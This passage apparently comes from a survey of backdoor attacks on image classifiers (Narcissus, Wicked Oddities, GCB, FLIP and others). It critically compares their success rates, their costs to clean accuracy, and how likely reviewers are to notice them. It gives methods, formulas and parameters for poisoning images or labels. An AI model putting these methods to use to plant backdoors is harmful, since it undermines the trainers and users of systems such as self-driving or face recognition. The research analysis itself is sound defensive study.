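The success rates for Narcissus depend on using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. In the training images, no pixel changes by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker triples the pattern for test images, so their pixels can change by up to 48. Zeng and colleagues argue that people inspect test images less closely because a deployed system has to respond at once. Their argument is reasonable for an uploaded file that nobody will look at, but less so if a guard is watching the screen.

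Later papers repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim and got very different results:

| Work | Altered images | Largest pixel change in training | Largest pixel change at test time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16 | 48 | 97.4% |
| *Wicked Oddities* | 25 | As in the original | As in the original | 56.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 | As in the original | As in the original | 92% |
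| Yu and colleagues | 500 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| *Checkerboard* | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| *Checkerboard* | 20 | 10 | 15 | 1.0% |

Yu and colleagues' two results show how much magnifying the trigger contributes. Success fell from 92% to 50% when they held the test trigger to the training limit, even though they used 20 times as many altered images as Zeng and colleagues. *Checkerboard* also lists 50.1% for Narcissus with 500 images, but this is probably not a separate confirmation, because its figures for several other attacks also match those of Yu and colleagues.

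Trigger strength does not explain all the differences. In the original experiments, a pattern that changed training pixels by at most 2 succeeded about 31% of the time with 25 images. Even tripled, that pattern would be weaker than the one that succeeded 1.0% of the time in *Checkerboard*. The target class may matter, since Zeng and colleagues targeted the bird class while the other papers target airplanes by default. The victim's training may also differ in ways that none of the papers tests separately. An attacker with images from one class can control none of these factors, so 97% is better read as an achievable success rate than as the expected one.

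At least one other group has made the attack work on new data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper about removing backdoors, reports working Narcissus triggers for CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, made with a surrogate trained on a different dataset.

### A trigger shown to a camera

Zeng and colleagues also tested a version for physical objects, in which the trigger was a small square instead of a pattern over the whole image, and the attacker could not magnify it. The square's position, angle and colours can vary in a camera image, so they searched for a pattern that worked on average over many random positions, rotations and colour shifts. They put it on 50 bullfrog pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18, and then held a phone displaying the square in front of various objects.

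The network's output changed to "bullfrog" when the optimised square appeared. Networks trained with a plain white square or a square of random noise did not respond to those squares. The evidence is a video demonstration without a success rate, so it shows that the attack can work through a camera but not how often.

Attack success may also vary from one training run to the next. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which attacks face recognition with real objects, reports that success could be high in one run and much lower in another when only the random seed changed. The study used photographs of just ten people, and its attack relies on gradient matching, so the instability may not carry over fully to Narcissus.

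### Altering the least typical images

*Wicked Oddities* keeps the trigger unchanged and studies which images of the class the attacker should alter. A network learns little from a trigger on an image it already recognises, so the best images to alter should be those that least resemble the rest of their class, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle.

Measuring directly how hard an image is to learn requires a network trained on all the classes, which this attacker does not have. They use a public encoder instead. If $z_i$ is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for image $x_i$, the distance between two images is

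$$d(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

and the score of an image is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the same class:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j)$$

The attacker alters the images with the highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 class, these scores correlated at 0.50 with a direct measure of difficulty, so the encoder is a rough guide to difficulty. Even so, the attack's success rate rose steadily as the attacker moved from typical images to atypical ones. Neighbourhood size made little difference. With a striped trigger, the success rate was 82% for 5 neighbours and 77% for 5,000, compared with 61% for images chosen at random.

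The experiments compared encoders trained with and without human labels. They also tested an alternative in which the attacker trains a surrogate to distinguish the target class from unrelated public images, then alters the images that are hardest for the surrogate to classify. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim and 250 altered images (5% of the target class). The stripe pattern comes from Barni and colleagues.

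| How the attacker chose images | Patch | Blended picture | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.81% | 28.94% | 50.28% |
| Public encoder trained without labels | 86.24% | 44.64% | 76.35% |
| Public encoder trained with labels | 90.01% | 47.68% | 81.65% |
| Surrogate trained on unrelated images as one class | 82.34% | 42.99% | 72.93% |

With the patch, 250 atypical images were more effective than 1,000 random ones, which gave 78.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The blended picture also improved but remained weak, reaching only about 67% even with 1,000 well-chosen images. Good selection helps a network learn a trigger, but it does not make up for the trigger being hard to learn.

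Image selection also works with Narcissus. In the rerun with 25 images, choosing atypical ones raised the success rate from 56.2% to 89.7%, and choosing the most typical ones cut it to 13.1%. This is the largest effect of image choice in these experiments. Wu et al. (2025) argue in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* that designers should choose images and triggers together.

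The advice seems to contradict *Diversity Matters*, where representative images worked best and a method that selected some outliers did badly. The difference comes from the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the wrong label already makes each image hard to fit, so the attacker does best with images that cover the full range of inputs on which they will use the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, so the attacker has to find images that are hard to fit even with the right label. *Diversity Matters* treats selection for clean-label attacks as a separate problem.

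A human reviewer who checks each class in turn might still catch the most successful version, which poisons 5% of one class, although *Wicked Oddities* describes its poison rates as very hard to spot. Someone who opened 20 random pictures from that class would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one with the patch, which has a visible black-and-white design. They would have only about a 10% chance of opening one of the 25 Narcissus images, and the faint pattern in those would be easier to miss.

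### Faces, traffic signs and other networks

The gains were much smaller when the images differed from the encoder's training data. On German traffic signs, with 75 altered images and a ResNet-18 victim, an encoder trained without labels raised the patch's success rate from 5.7% to 10.4%, the blended picture's from 36.4% to 39.4%, and the stripes' from 47.6% to 54.9%. The encoder trained with labels had done better on CIFAR-10, which resembles its training data, but on traffic signs it usually did worse with the patch and stripes.

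Selection did not always help on traffic signs, although *Wicked Oddities* calls the improvements consistent. When the attacker trained a surrogate that kept the unrelated images in their original classes, selection often did worse than random selection. Against a VGG19 victim, it lowered the success rate of the blended picture from 24.9% to 16.6% and that of the stripes from 32.0% to 27.9%.

Face recognition is the paper's main example of a one-class provider, and it proved difficult. The test used 50 people from PubFig, with 322 photographs of the target person and stripes as the trigger:

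| Share of the person's photographs altered | Random choice | Encoder trained without labels | Encoder trained with labels | Surrogate trained on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (64 photographs) | 13.2% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| 50% (161 photographs) | 29.3% | 62.1% | 40.4% | 48.3% |

An attacker who altered half of their photographs would still fail more than a third of the time. Narcissus succeeded 99.89% of the time on faces from the same collection with three altered photographs, though it used different people and a magnified trigger. For faces, the design of the trigger appears to matter far more than the choice of photographs.

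Results on vision transformers were also mixed. With 500 altered images, selection raised the patch's success rate from 11.3% to 47.2% on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10. On a second transformer, trained on traffic signs, selection raised the patch's success rate only from 6.7% to 7.5%, but raised the blended picture's from 26.9% to 54.7%. An attacker who does not know the victim's network or its other classes could not predict which trigger would benefit from selection.

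Providers with few images are at a further disadvantage. When the attacker added stripes to 10% of the images in a traffic-sign class, selecting which images to alter raised the attack's success rate from 48.1% to 57.1% for a class of 1,500 images and from 16.3% to 27.8% for a class of 150. The gain for the smaller class is notable because the attacker altered only 15 images, but the attack would still fail on most signs.

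### How little the attacker needs to know

Zeng and colleagues describe their setting as one of almost minimal information. This is a fair description of what the attacker knows about the victim's model, which excludes both the architecture and the training procedure, but it is less fair for the data. To attack CIFAR-10, the attacker used images from the target class and Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images, which is twice as many as the victim had. The attacker also had to know what kind of classifier the victim was building to choose suitable public images.

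The original 2022 abstract described the attack as "based only on the knowledge of representative examples from the target class". The 2023 abstract adds "public out-of-distribution data", which is more accurate. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* still describes the attack as needing only limited knowledge of representative target examples.

*Wicked Oddities* claims to assume an even more restricted attacker, because its encoder method requires no extra data or training from the attacker. The method still relies on extra data, though, because someone else trained the encoder on ImageNet. The smaller gains on faces and traffic signs suggest that the attack depends on how well ImageNet's images match the victim's.

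| Attack | Images from other classes | Training by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | A large public collection related to the task | A surrogate, in two stages |
| *Wicked Oddities* with a public encoder | None directly, but the encoder learned from ImageNet | None |
| *Wicked Oddities* with a surrogate | A public collection, which may be unrelated | A surrogate |
| *Checkerboard* | None | None |

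This extra material is public, so an attacker can download it without contacting the trainer. That makes it much easier to get than the victim's own training set. The attacker may not need every image of their class either. In *Wicked Oddities*, an attacker with only 1,000 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class still reached 68.9% with stripes, compared with 76.4% for an attacker with all of them.

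On a stricter reading, "minimal" would describe *Checkerboard* better, since its attacker needs only images from the target class. On CIFAR-100, with 50 altered images (10% of the target class), its attack succeeded 96.4% of the time without magnification, compared with 11.4% for Narcissus under the same limits. It also reached 100% on a set of celebrity faces with 20 altered images. However, the eight classes in that set were combinations of make-up, smiles and open mouths, so the result does not show that one user could plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system. Preparing the altered images took less than a tenth of a second, while Narcissus and the other attacks that optimise their images generally took between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

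## Experiments with annotators who use features already in the images

An annotator can change only labels, so the most direct option is to use a trigger that already appears in some of the training images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cloudy weather. If an annotator assigns the target label to every picture taken on a cloudy day, a network may learn to predict the target class from cloudy light.

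The example also shows why this is difficult. Clouds are common, so the annotator would have to change many labels. If they changed only some, the correctly labeled cloudy pictures would teach the network to ignore the weather. To use the backdoor, the attacker would need a cloudy picture or a way to make a sunny one look cloudy.

Researchers call triggers of this kind semantic. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) defines them as features that can be present in an unmodified input, such as a rare car colour, and adds that only a small fraction of inputs should have the feature. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) lists other examples, including racing stripes on cars and striped walls behind them, and notes that semantic backdoors have been studied less than those that use added patterns.

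### Objects as triggers

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole image. Their trigger was a wall. In every training picture that contained both a wall and a person (nearly 20% of the training set), they changed the label of the person's pixels to "palm" without altering the picture. On test pictures with the trigger, three networks labelled 72% to 76% of the person's pixels "palm". When the trigger was a black line drawn on the images, the figures were 78% to 83%.

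The gap was wider in a second version, where the attacker wanted the model to label every pixel "wall". The natural trigger succeeded on 51% to 72% of pixels and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by six to seven points. The black line succeeded on more than 99% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. So an attack that changes only labels was possible in 2021, but it was weaker than one with an added pattern and easier for the trainer to notice.

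Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers. They drew a graph in which each kind of object is a point and a line joins two objects that appear in the same pictures. A promising trigger has many strong connections, meaning that it often appears alongside many other kinds of object. They then picked classes that appear with the trigger but rarely with one another, so that the network would not mistake one of them for the trigger. They found jeans, wheels and chairs in Open Images, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet.

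Researchers built datasets of about ten classes around the three best-connected triggers in Open Images, and relabelled pictures containing the trigger until these made up 20% of the training data. On average, the networks assigned 68% of test pictures containing the trigger to the target class. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. When the classes were allowed to overlap, the attack success rate was 63% and clean accuracy was 58%. With jeans as the trigger, the success rate ranged from 61% to 75% across four architectures.

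The loss of seven points probably understates the harm to accuracy, because Wenger and colleagues measured clean accuracy on pictures without the trigger. A trainer whose test set included people in jeans would see a larger loss. Wenger and colleagues also chose the classes in each dataset, because they wanted to give researchers material for studying physical triggers, whereas an annotator has to work with the classes the trainer chose.

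### Combinations of objects

A combination of objects is rarer than any object in it, which gives an annotator more control over how many images contain the trigger. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to multi-label classifiers, which list every object in a picture instead of choosing one class. Their annotator does not know the victim's network or need a surrogate model. The annotator counts how often each combination of labels occurs, discards combinations that are long, very common or very rare, and chooses the remaining one that could do the most damage. Their main example is the combination of a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, which matters for self-driving cars.

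When a picture contains the trigger, the attacker can pursue any of three goals:

- **Disappearance:** the model misses an object that is there, such as the traffic light.
- **Appearance:** the model reports an object that is not there, such as a truck.
- **Misclassification:** the model reports one object as another, such as the car as a truck.

The annotator removes the label of the object least expected alongside the others, or adds the label of the one most expected, so the altered list still looks plausible. A reviewer could easily mistake a missing "traffic light" label for an oversight.

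Chen and colleagues mainly tested disappearance. On the Pascal VOC datasets from 2007 and 2012, which cover 20 kinds of object, the trigger was a person with a car, and they altered the labels of 5% of the training images. On MS-COCO, which covers 80 kinds, the trigger was the street scene, and they altered the labels of 1.5% of the images, or about 1,200. They attacked two networks with different designs.

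| Dataset | Victim | Error on trigger images without a backdoor | Attack success, model with the best clean score | Highest attack success during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 9.4% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 23.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 10.4% | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 27.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| MS-COCO | ML-Decoder | 9.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
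| MS-COCO | ML-GCN | 36.6% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

The paper's headline success rate of 98.2% is the highest reached at any point in training. A trainer would normally keep the version that scores best on clean images, and its success rate was 96.1%. Both figures leave out images that a network without a backdoor already got wrong. On MS-COCO, the clean ML-GCN missed the traffic light in more than a third of the street scenes, so the 96.1% applies only to the rest.

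Chen and colleagues compared triggers made of two to six objects, using 280 altered images for each, and found that the attack became less successful as the number of objects grew. A trigger with more objects has more partial versions, such as a pedestrian and a car without a traffic light. Images with only a partial version keep their correct labels, which weakens the rule the attacker wants the network to learn.

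### What an average can hide

Chen and colleagues measured the damage to ordinary performance by mean average precision. Average precision measures how well the model ranks pictures that contain one kind of object above pictures that do not, and the mean is over all kinds of object. On VOC 2007, this score fell from 95.2 to 93.7 for ML-Decoder and from 90.8 to 89.9 for ML-GCN. They concluded that a trainer could hardly find the backdoor by checking performance.

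The conclusion holds only for a trainer who looks at just the average. With 20 kinds of object, a 1.5-point fall in the mean could come from a 30-point fall in one of them. Xu and colleagues later reran the attack on many combinations that each appear in about 5% of the images. In their multi-label results, the mean score on VOC 2007 was 91.8, but the source class scored only 74.8. On VOC 2012 the figures were 91.3 and 72.6. They reported that the source class lost around 20 points, which a trainer would see at once in a list of scores by class. The attack's success rate also depended heavily on the combination, averaging 87.5% on VOC 2007 with a standard deviation of 14 points.

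Rong and colleagues raise a different objection, that the attack is not a backdoor in the traditional sense. The trigger is a set of whole objects, so the attacker cannot add it to a picture of their choice with a small change. That seems too strict, since an attacker can stage a scene or wait for one, and a street corner with a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light is not hard to find. It is harder to answer their second point, that a combination of labels cannot serve as a trigger in a dataset where each image has only one label, such as CIFAR-10.

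### A feature in one corner

For datasets of that kind, Rong and colleagues looked for a feature that meets three requirements. The share of images with the feature must match the share of labels the annotator can change, because any image that had the feature but kept its correct label would contradict the rule. The feature must be simple enough for the network to learn before some other shortcut. And a small change must be enough to add the feature to any image, which rules out cloudy weather.

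Their solution is a score based on a small square in the bottom right corner of the image, 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\text{colours } i}\ \sum_{\text{pixels } j \text{ in the corner}} K_j\, x_{i,j}$$

The weights $K_j$ are random numbers. The annotator ranks all training images by score and gives the top 5% the target label. Ranking meets the first requirement exactly for any weights. The score is a plain weighted sum, much like what a single filter in a convolutional network computes, so it should be easy to learn. At test time, the attacker can use an image that already scores highly or raise an image's score by slightly changing its corner pixels.

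Rong and colleagues report two success rates, one for images that naturally have the feature and one for images that they modified. Both rates exclude images from the target class.

| Dataset | Victim | Success on images with the natural feature | Success on modified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Simple fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

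A trained network without a backdoor would score close to zero on either measure, so the annotator clearly planted a backdoor in all three, without using any information about the victims. But on CIFAR-10, the modified images failed more often than they succeeded, even with labels changed on 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 images. One likely reason is that Rong and colleagues limited how far the corner could change, which left some images short of the required score. When they optimised the weights so that smaller changes would be enough, success rose on modified images and fell on natural ones. They suggest that the optimised score is a more complicated pattern, which the network learns less precisely. With only 2% of labels changed, most modified images failed.

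The choice of a corner is another weakness. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that complicated data augmentation (random changes to images during training) could badly disrupt the shortcut. Even random crops and flips may be a problem, as they were for Turner and colleagues' corner trigger.

### Why natural triggers cost clean accuracy

A natural trigger also turns up in ordinary test images, like the trucks at dusk in the theory section, and a short formula gives the cost. Let $q$ be the share of test images that have the feature and do not belong to the target class, and let $s$ be the success rate on those images. The backdoor then produces wrong answers on a share of the clean test set equal to

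$$\text{errors on clean images} = q \times s$$

In the ResNet-20 experiment, about 5% of images have the feature and roughly 90% of these belong to other classes, so $q$ is about 4.5%. With $s$ at 89.9%, the backdoor would make the network misclassify about 4% of ordinary test images. Clean accuracy would fall by slightly less than four points, since the network would have misclassified some of those images without the backdoor.

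A data provider avoids this cost, because a pattern that the attacker invented has a $q$ of zero.

Xu and colleagues measured how much earlier label-only attacks reduce clean accuracy. One attack that changed 10% of the labels succeeded on 50.9% of images and reduced clean accuracy by 8.6 points, averaged over six datasets. In the version published in 2026, they call the loss directly proportional to the poison rate. In a revised version, they withdraw this and say that the loss depends on which rule the network learns. This follows from the formula above, where a network that responds only weakly to the natural feature has a low $s$ and so loses little accuracy. The attack can still work on such a network if the attacker can make the feature much stronger at test time than it is in ordinary images.

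### A generative network that looks for the trigger

Xu and colleagues built their attack, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), to find such a feature automatically. The feature must already exist in the data, images with it must be easy to tell from images without it, and it must be unrelated to the real classes. An orange tint might qualify if a few images of every class have it, but antlers would not, because they identify deer.

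The method trains three networks together. A generator $G$ takes a real image $x$, its class $y$ and a switch $c$ that is 0 or 1, and produces a changed version of the image. A discriminator $D$ tries to tell these versions from real images. A recogniser $Q$ looks at a changed image and tries to guess how the switch was set. The training objective is

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\hat x,y))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \hat x,y)], \qquad \hat x = G(x,c,y)$$

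The first two terms reward the generator for images that pass as real, which keeps the feature close to something that exists in the data. The last term rewards it for making the two switch settings easy to tell apart, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these aims. The switch is set at random, independently of the class, and all three networks receive the class as input. Training therefore encourages the generator to vary something within each class, such as the background colour of horses, instead of turning horses into ships.

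After training, the annotator uses the recogniser to score the real training images outside the target class and gives the target label to those that look most like the output for $c=1$. At test time, the attacker passes an image through the generator with the switch set to 1 and submits the result to the victim's network.

The generator, not the attacker, determines the trigger. On most datasets it used colour, sometimes combined with position or contrast, while on the grey images of MNIST it varied features such as stroke thickness. Changing how fast the generator learned could change the trigger from a colour to a frame around the image.

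### How close the test images must be

In the revised version, Xu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the success rate. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the trained victim fails to give the target label to a real image of the kind that the annotator selected. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between those selected images and the triggered ones, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one event. Then

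$$\text{attack success rate} \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon$$

"The network outputs the target class" is one such event. It has probability $1-\delta$ for the selected images, so its probability for the triggered images is at least $1-\delta-\varepsilon$. For example, if the network fails on 3% of selected images and the distance is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

The argument does not depend on the victim's architecture, which suits a black-box attacker. But in practice $\varepsilon$ is very hard to measure for images. Two collections that look alike to a person can be almost as far apart as the measure allows, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

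The experiments also suggest that resemblance is only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10, success on triggered test images was close to 100% after four passes through the training data, while success on the relabelled training images lagged behind. If the triggered images worked only because they resembled the relabelled ones, they should not have done better. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the selected images show the feature to varying degrees, often weakly, while the generator produces a strong version. This would also explain why clean accuracy drops so little, because ordinary images rarely show the feature strongly enough to activate the backdoor.

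### Success rates and the contribution of each part

The table below, from the paper's ablation study, shows attack success for the full method and for versions with one component removed. The percentages in the headings are shares of the images outside the target class. They correspond to 450, 225 and 45 changed labels on CIFAR-10, and to about 495, 248 and 50 on CIFAR-100.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 0.5% | CIFAR-100, 0.1% |
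|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 92.1% | 45.9% |
| No discriminator | 9.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| No reward for separable images | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% | 28.7% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| No class information | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.3% | 84.7% | 68.4% | 34.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 97.9% for CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, while this table gives 100.0%. The difference hardly affects the argument, but it shows that the figures are not exact to the decimal. Xu and colleagues also say that 0.1% is enough for a successful attack. This is true for CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the attack failed more than half the time at that rate.

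Forty-five wrong labels are fewer than the roughly 75 altered images that Turner and colleagues needed for the ordinary stamp-and-relabel attack on CIFAR-10. A reviewer who checked 100 random images with the target label would have about a 59% chance of seeing at least one of the 45 mislabeled images, compared with about 99% if 225 were mislabeled.

Removing the discriminator ruined the attack. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the generator learned to fool the recogniser with changes that had no effect on the victim model. The test without the reward for separable images is harder to interpret, because it also changed how the annotator picked images. For this test, Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest images in the dataset and trained the generator to imitate them, so the 42.9% is the success rate of a simple trigger chosen by hand. The published version concludes that such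 triggers do not work, but the revision limits the conclusion to this particular trigger, which is all that one example can support.

### What the generator needs to know

The success rate of the version without class information is misleading on CIFAR-10, where it is almost as high as that of the version with class information. Xu and colleagues changed every training and test image with the generator, kept the original labels and trained a new network on the result. The new network reached 91.2% accuracy with class information, close to the 93.9% for unchanged images, but only 14.3% without it. Without class information, the generator had made nearly all the images look much the same. It had mostly erased the objects in them, such as trucks, so the attack was no longer making a network misread those objects.

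The full method passes this test, but the test is lenient because it shows only that a network trained on the changed pictures can still learn their classes. A network trained on ordinary pictures might not recognise the changed ones.

All the tests of the full method also gave the generator the true class of each test image. Someone who wants their own photograph misclassified would know its class, but an attacker who wants to process many unknown images automatically would have to estimate their classes. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much errors in those estimates would reduce the attack's effectiveness.

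The generator also has to process the whole image, so the attacker must be able to submit an image file. Holding an object up to a camera, as in the experiments with jeans or street scenes, would not reproduce the trigger. GCB's trigger is natural only in that unaltered training images contain enough of it for the network to learn.

On multi-label images, GCB succeeded less often than the attack of Chen and colleagues but was harder to notice. With 5% of the VOC 2007 data relabelled, GCB succeeded 67.5% of the time, 20 percentage points less than the other attack, but average precision for the source class was 93.5, compared with 74.8 under the other attack.

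### Unfamiliar victims and limited access

The annotator trains the three networks without a surrogate for the victim's classifier, so there is no guess about the architecture that could turn out wrong. Xu and colleagues trained four different architectures on labels that GCB had chosen, with 1% of the non-target images relabelled. Their architecture comparison in the supplement gives these success rates:

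| Victim | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 100% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| VGG-11 | 100% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.9% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer) | 100% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

The rates vary by less than six points within any dataset. EfficientNet-B0 classified only 73.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, so it learned the backdoor much better than the real task. The transformer result is not comparable with the lower 36% to 50% that *Checkerboard* reports for transformers trained from scratch, because Xu and colleagues used far more altered examples and their transformer's 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it started from pretrained weights. The published version calls the attack architecture-agnostic, while the revision claims only that it worked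 on the architectures tested. The results are still good evidence that an annotator can plant a backdoor without knowing the victim's network. FLIP, the label-only attack covered in the next section, depends more on guessing the network correctly.

The attack depends more on how much of the data the annotator can see. In the main experiments the annotator could see the whole training set, but a large labelling project would normally divide the images among many workers. Xu and colleagues therefore limited the annotator to 10% of the images, both for training the generator and for choosing labels to change. They report that the attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. On CIFAR-100 the success rate was 68.2%. An annotator with 10% of that dataset sees only about 50 images per class, so the generator has little data for learning how images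 within a class vary.

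## Experiments with annotators who choose label changes to fit a given trigger

GCB searches the training images for a feature that can act as the trigger. An annotator might instead want to use a particular trigger, such as a faint pattern of stripes that is easy to add to any image file. No training image contains the stripes, so the annotator cannot relabel the images that have them. Jha and colleagues still planted backdoors for such triggers by changing only labels. Their method, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), starts from the trigger and works out which labels to change.

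### Imitating a backdoored network

Suppose the annotator wants a network to classify striped trucks as deer. Let $\tilde y$ be the full list of training labels after the annotator's changes. The best list would solve

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \text{ASR}(\theta_{\tilde y}) + \lambda\,\text{CA}(\theta_{\tilde y}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_{\tilde y} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), \tilde y_i\big)$$

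ASR is the attack success rate, CA is clean accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the annotator gives to clean accuracy. The trainer's minimisation is nested inside the annotator's maximisation, so the annotator would have to train a whole network to evaluate one list of labels. CIFAR-10 has $10^{50{,}000}$ possible lists.

FLIP replaces this search with imitation of a backdoored network's training. The annotator first trains their own network, called an expert, with the ordinary stamp-and-relabel method. For CIFAR-10, Jha and colleagues added a striped copy of each of the 5,000 truck images to the training set and labelled the copies "deer". The annotator cannot give the expert or its altered images to the trainer, but they can record how the expert's weights change during training, then look for labels that make ordinary images change the weights in the same way.

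This is possible because a label controls the effect that an image has on the network. With cross-entropy loss, one image $x$ pushes the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)\,\nabla_\theta f_c(x)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the probability that the label gives to it. The image determines the available directions $\nabla_\theta f_c(x)$, one for each class, and the label determines how far the weights move along each of them. No single clean image is likely to push the weights exactly as a striped truck labelled "deer" would. A whole batch of clean images offers many directions, and the right labels can combine them into a similar push. Souri and colleagues used the same principle when they adjusted images to match the gradient of a backdoor, whereas FLIP keeps the images and adjusts the labels.

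The method works with soft labels at this stage, which spread probability over several classes, because the annotator can adjust them gradually. It picks a moment in the expert's training when the weights were $\theta_k$ and compares two steps from there. One step uses the expert's own batch and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the stripes removed and the soft labels in place, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The loss measures how far apart the two steps end:

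$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\rVert^2}$$

The loss is 0 if the clean images move the weights exactly as the poisoned ones did, and 1 if the weights don't move at all. Dividing by the length of the expert's step keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. The annotator repeats the comparison at many points in training and adjusts the soft labels to lower the loss.

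If the loss were zero at every step, training on clean images with these labels would reproduce the expert, including its backdoor. In practice, the match is imperfect and the victim starts from different random weights, so success depends on small errors not growing too much over a full training run. Jha and colleagues found that early in the expert's training, the soft labels pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as correct labels would. After about 200 batches, a little less than one pass through the data, the direction switched abruptly to that of the poisoned data, and the matching loss fell at the same time.

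The method needs an expert with some training. When Jha and colleagues used an untrained network as the expert, 1,000 label changes gave a 12.1% success rate, compared with 85.0% for experts trained for one pass over the data.

### From soft labels to changed labels

A crowdsourcing worker has to choose one class per image, so FLIP turns its soft labels into ordinary ones. It represents each soft label by a list of raw scores $\ell_c$, one per class, and ranks the images by

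$$s(x) = \max_{c \neq y} \ell_c - \ell_y$$

Each image's score is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class $y$. A picture of a truck might have scores of 2.9 for "deer", 1.2 for "truck" and 0.3 for "ship", and far lower scores for everything else. Its soft label would give about 80% to "deer", 15% to "truck" and 6% to "ship", and the image's score would be $2.9 - 1.2 = 1.7$. Another truck with 2.1 for "deer" and 3.0 for "truck" would score $-0.9$. An annotator who could change only one of the two labels would relabel the first truck as a deer. With a budget of $m$ changes, the annotator relabels the $m$ images with the highest scores, giving each its highest-scoring wrong class.

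This rule doesn't require the annotator to relabel trucks or to use the label "deer". In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam examined 1,500 label changes. Of these, 1,297 were made to trucks and 1,209 used the new label "deer", so at least 1,006 relabeled trucks as deer. When the goal was to make the network mistake dogs for cats, 1,416 changes were made to dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat".

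Most of these labels would look plainly wrong to a person. After 1,500 changes, about a fifth of the images labelled "deer" show something else, so a reviewer who opened ten of them at random would have nearly a 90% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

### Success with different triggers and datasets

Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, always with trucks as the source class and deer as the target. The stripe trigger changes almost every pixel slightly, the patch trigger puts a small black-and-white square in each corner, and the third trigger changes the colour of three pixels. Each result is an average over ten victim networks.

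| Changed labels | Share of training set | Success, stripes | Success, four-corner patch | Success, three pixels | Clean accuracy, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 89.9% |

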